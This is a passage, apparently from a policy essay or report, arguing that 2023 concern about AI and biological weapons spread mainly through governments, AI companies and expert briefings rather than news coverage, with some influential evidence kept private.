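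Biological weapons were therefore prominent mainly among governments, AI companies and the experts who advised them, so public alarm spread by the news probably does not explain the policies of 2023. A few articles could still have mattered if influential people read them, as Lentzos and colleagues suggest happened with the story about the MIT exercise. A concern that spreads mainly through briefings and expert reports gets less outside scrutiny than one widely covered in newspapers, and some of the most influential evidence here was also private.
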